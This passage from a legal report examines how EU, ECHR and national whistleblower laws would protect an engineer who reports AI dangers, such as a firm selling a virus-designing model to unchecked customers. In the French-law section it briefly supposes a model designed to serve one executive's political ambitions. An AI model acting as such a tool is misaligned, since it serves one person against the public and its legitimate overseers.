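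Suppose the engineer at the biotechnology firm tells a newspaper that the firm sells access to its virus-designing model without checking who the customers are. If the engineer gives it a genuine summary of the firm's tests, acts out of concern for the public and has found no authority with power over the model, most of the answers are in the engineer's favour. If the engineer also hands over the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, the damage could easily outweigh the public interest.

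The main limit is that the Convention binds states, not private employers. Halet challenged a conviction by a state court, but if the biotechnology firm dismisses the engineer, the engineer has to sue under national law and ask the national judge to respect Article 10. The engineer can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only after losing in the national courts, and the complaint is then against the state. Such complaints sometimes succeed. In *Heinisch v Germany* (2011), a nurse had lost her job after filing a criminal complaint about poor care at a nursing home. The Court ruled for her because the German courts had not fairly balanced her rights against her employer's interests.

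The Convention is also less convenient to rely on than the Directive. It does not create a presumption of retaliation or guarantee an order that keeps the engineer in their job. The engineer's good faith matters, so an employer can question their motives. Halet's final judgment came more than ten years after his disclosure. The Convention does not protect an engineer in San Francisco from an American employer, because the United States is not a party to it.

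### National laws that protect warnings of danger

Some national laws offer a quicker remedy. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers information that a person's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger, and the worker does not need to identify a breach. An engineer in Dublin could therefore warn about the virus-designing model or a dangerous model sold only in America. The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act has a similar category.

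French law is broader in one respect, because it protects people who report information about "a threat or harm to the general interest". This wording could cover a model designed to serve one executive's political ambitions, even if it threatened nobody's physical safety. The reporter must act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report.

Dutch law protects reports about dangers to public health and to people's safety if the public interest is at stake. It also protects reports about breaches of an employer's internal rules, but only if the rules impose a concrete obligation and the employer adopted them because a statute required it. A voluntary safety pledge would fail the second condition, and a Framework under the Code of Practice probably would too, since no law obliges a company to sign the Code.

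Germany gives a whistleblower with such a concern less protection, because its statute covers only listed breaches. The engineer may have a defence under German trade secrets law, which follows an EU directive and permits disclosures that reveal misconduct in order to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" can include unethical but lawful conduct. However, this defence applies to claims for disclosing a secret and does not prohibit the employer from dismissing the engineer.

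An engineer who relies on one of these broader laws to report a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to a national body, such as France's Defender of Rights or Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, than to the AI Office. The AI Office may welcome the warning, but Article 6(4) of the Directive protects reports to Union bodies only if they concern breaches within the Directive's scope. French law likewise lists Union institutions as recipients of information about such breaches. The engineer could ask the national body to inform the AI Office.

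### Proposals to widen the Directive

Article 27 of the Directive names one possible extension of its scope in particular, to workers' health and safety and working conditions. Many of the proposals made during the Commission's current evaluation cover the same subjects, but some would go further.

NEIWA proposed in April 2026 that the Directive set a broader minimum standard covering "serious wrongdoing", more areas of EU law and breaches of national law, with an exception for personal grievances. Covering breaches of national law would do little for an engineer whose company has broken no law. Covering "serious wrongdoing" might help, depending on how the term is defined. Selling a model that can design viruses to anonymous customers might qualify, but joining an industry-wide race probably would not.

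The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, studied the Directive in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania (technical annex, *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2026). The summary, *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, reports that many of the people consulted found the scope too narrow, especially for social and workplace matters. It warns that protecting reports only in specific areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage people from reporting. This contradicts the claim that the present limits make the law more certain.

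Campaigners for whistleblowers have other priorities. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) compares three studies of the Directive published early in the year. Their recommendations concentrate on remedies, penalties and support for whistleblowers, not on the kinds of concern that people can report. One study scored all 27 Member States against twenty standards, and they averaged 14.2 out of 20. The weakest result, 14.8% compliance, was for protecting reports that people make as part of their normal duties. This is a serious weakness for AI safety researchers, whose job is to find and report dangers. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may deny them protection by arguing that they were merely doing their work.

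Nowers also describes a fear that reopening the Directive could weaken it, because the EU is trying to reduce the regulatory burden on companies. Some campaigners may therefore prefer to leave the Directive as it is, even though it covers too little. In April, Nowers expected the Commission's evaluation report by the end of 2026, but the Commission was still working on the evaluation in late November.
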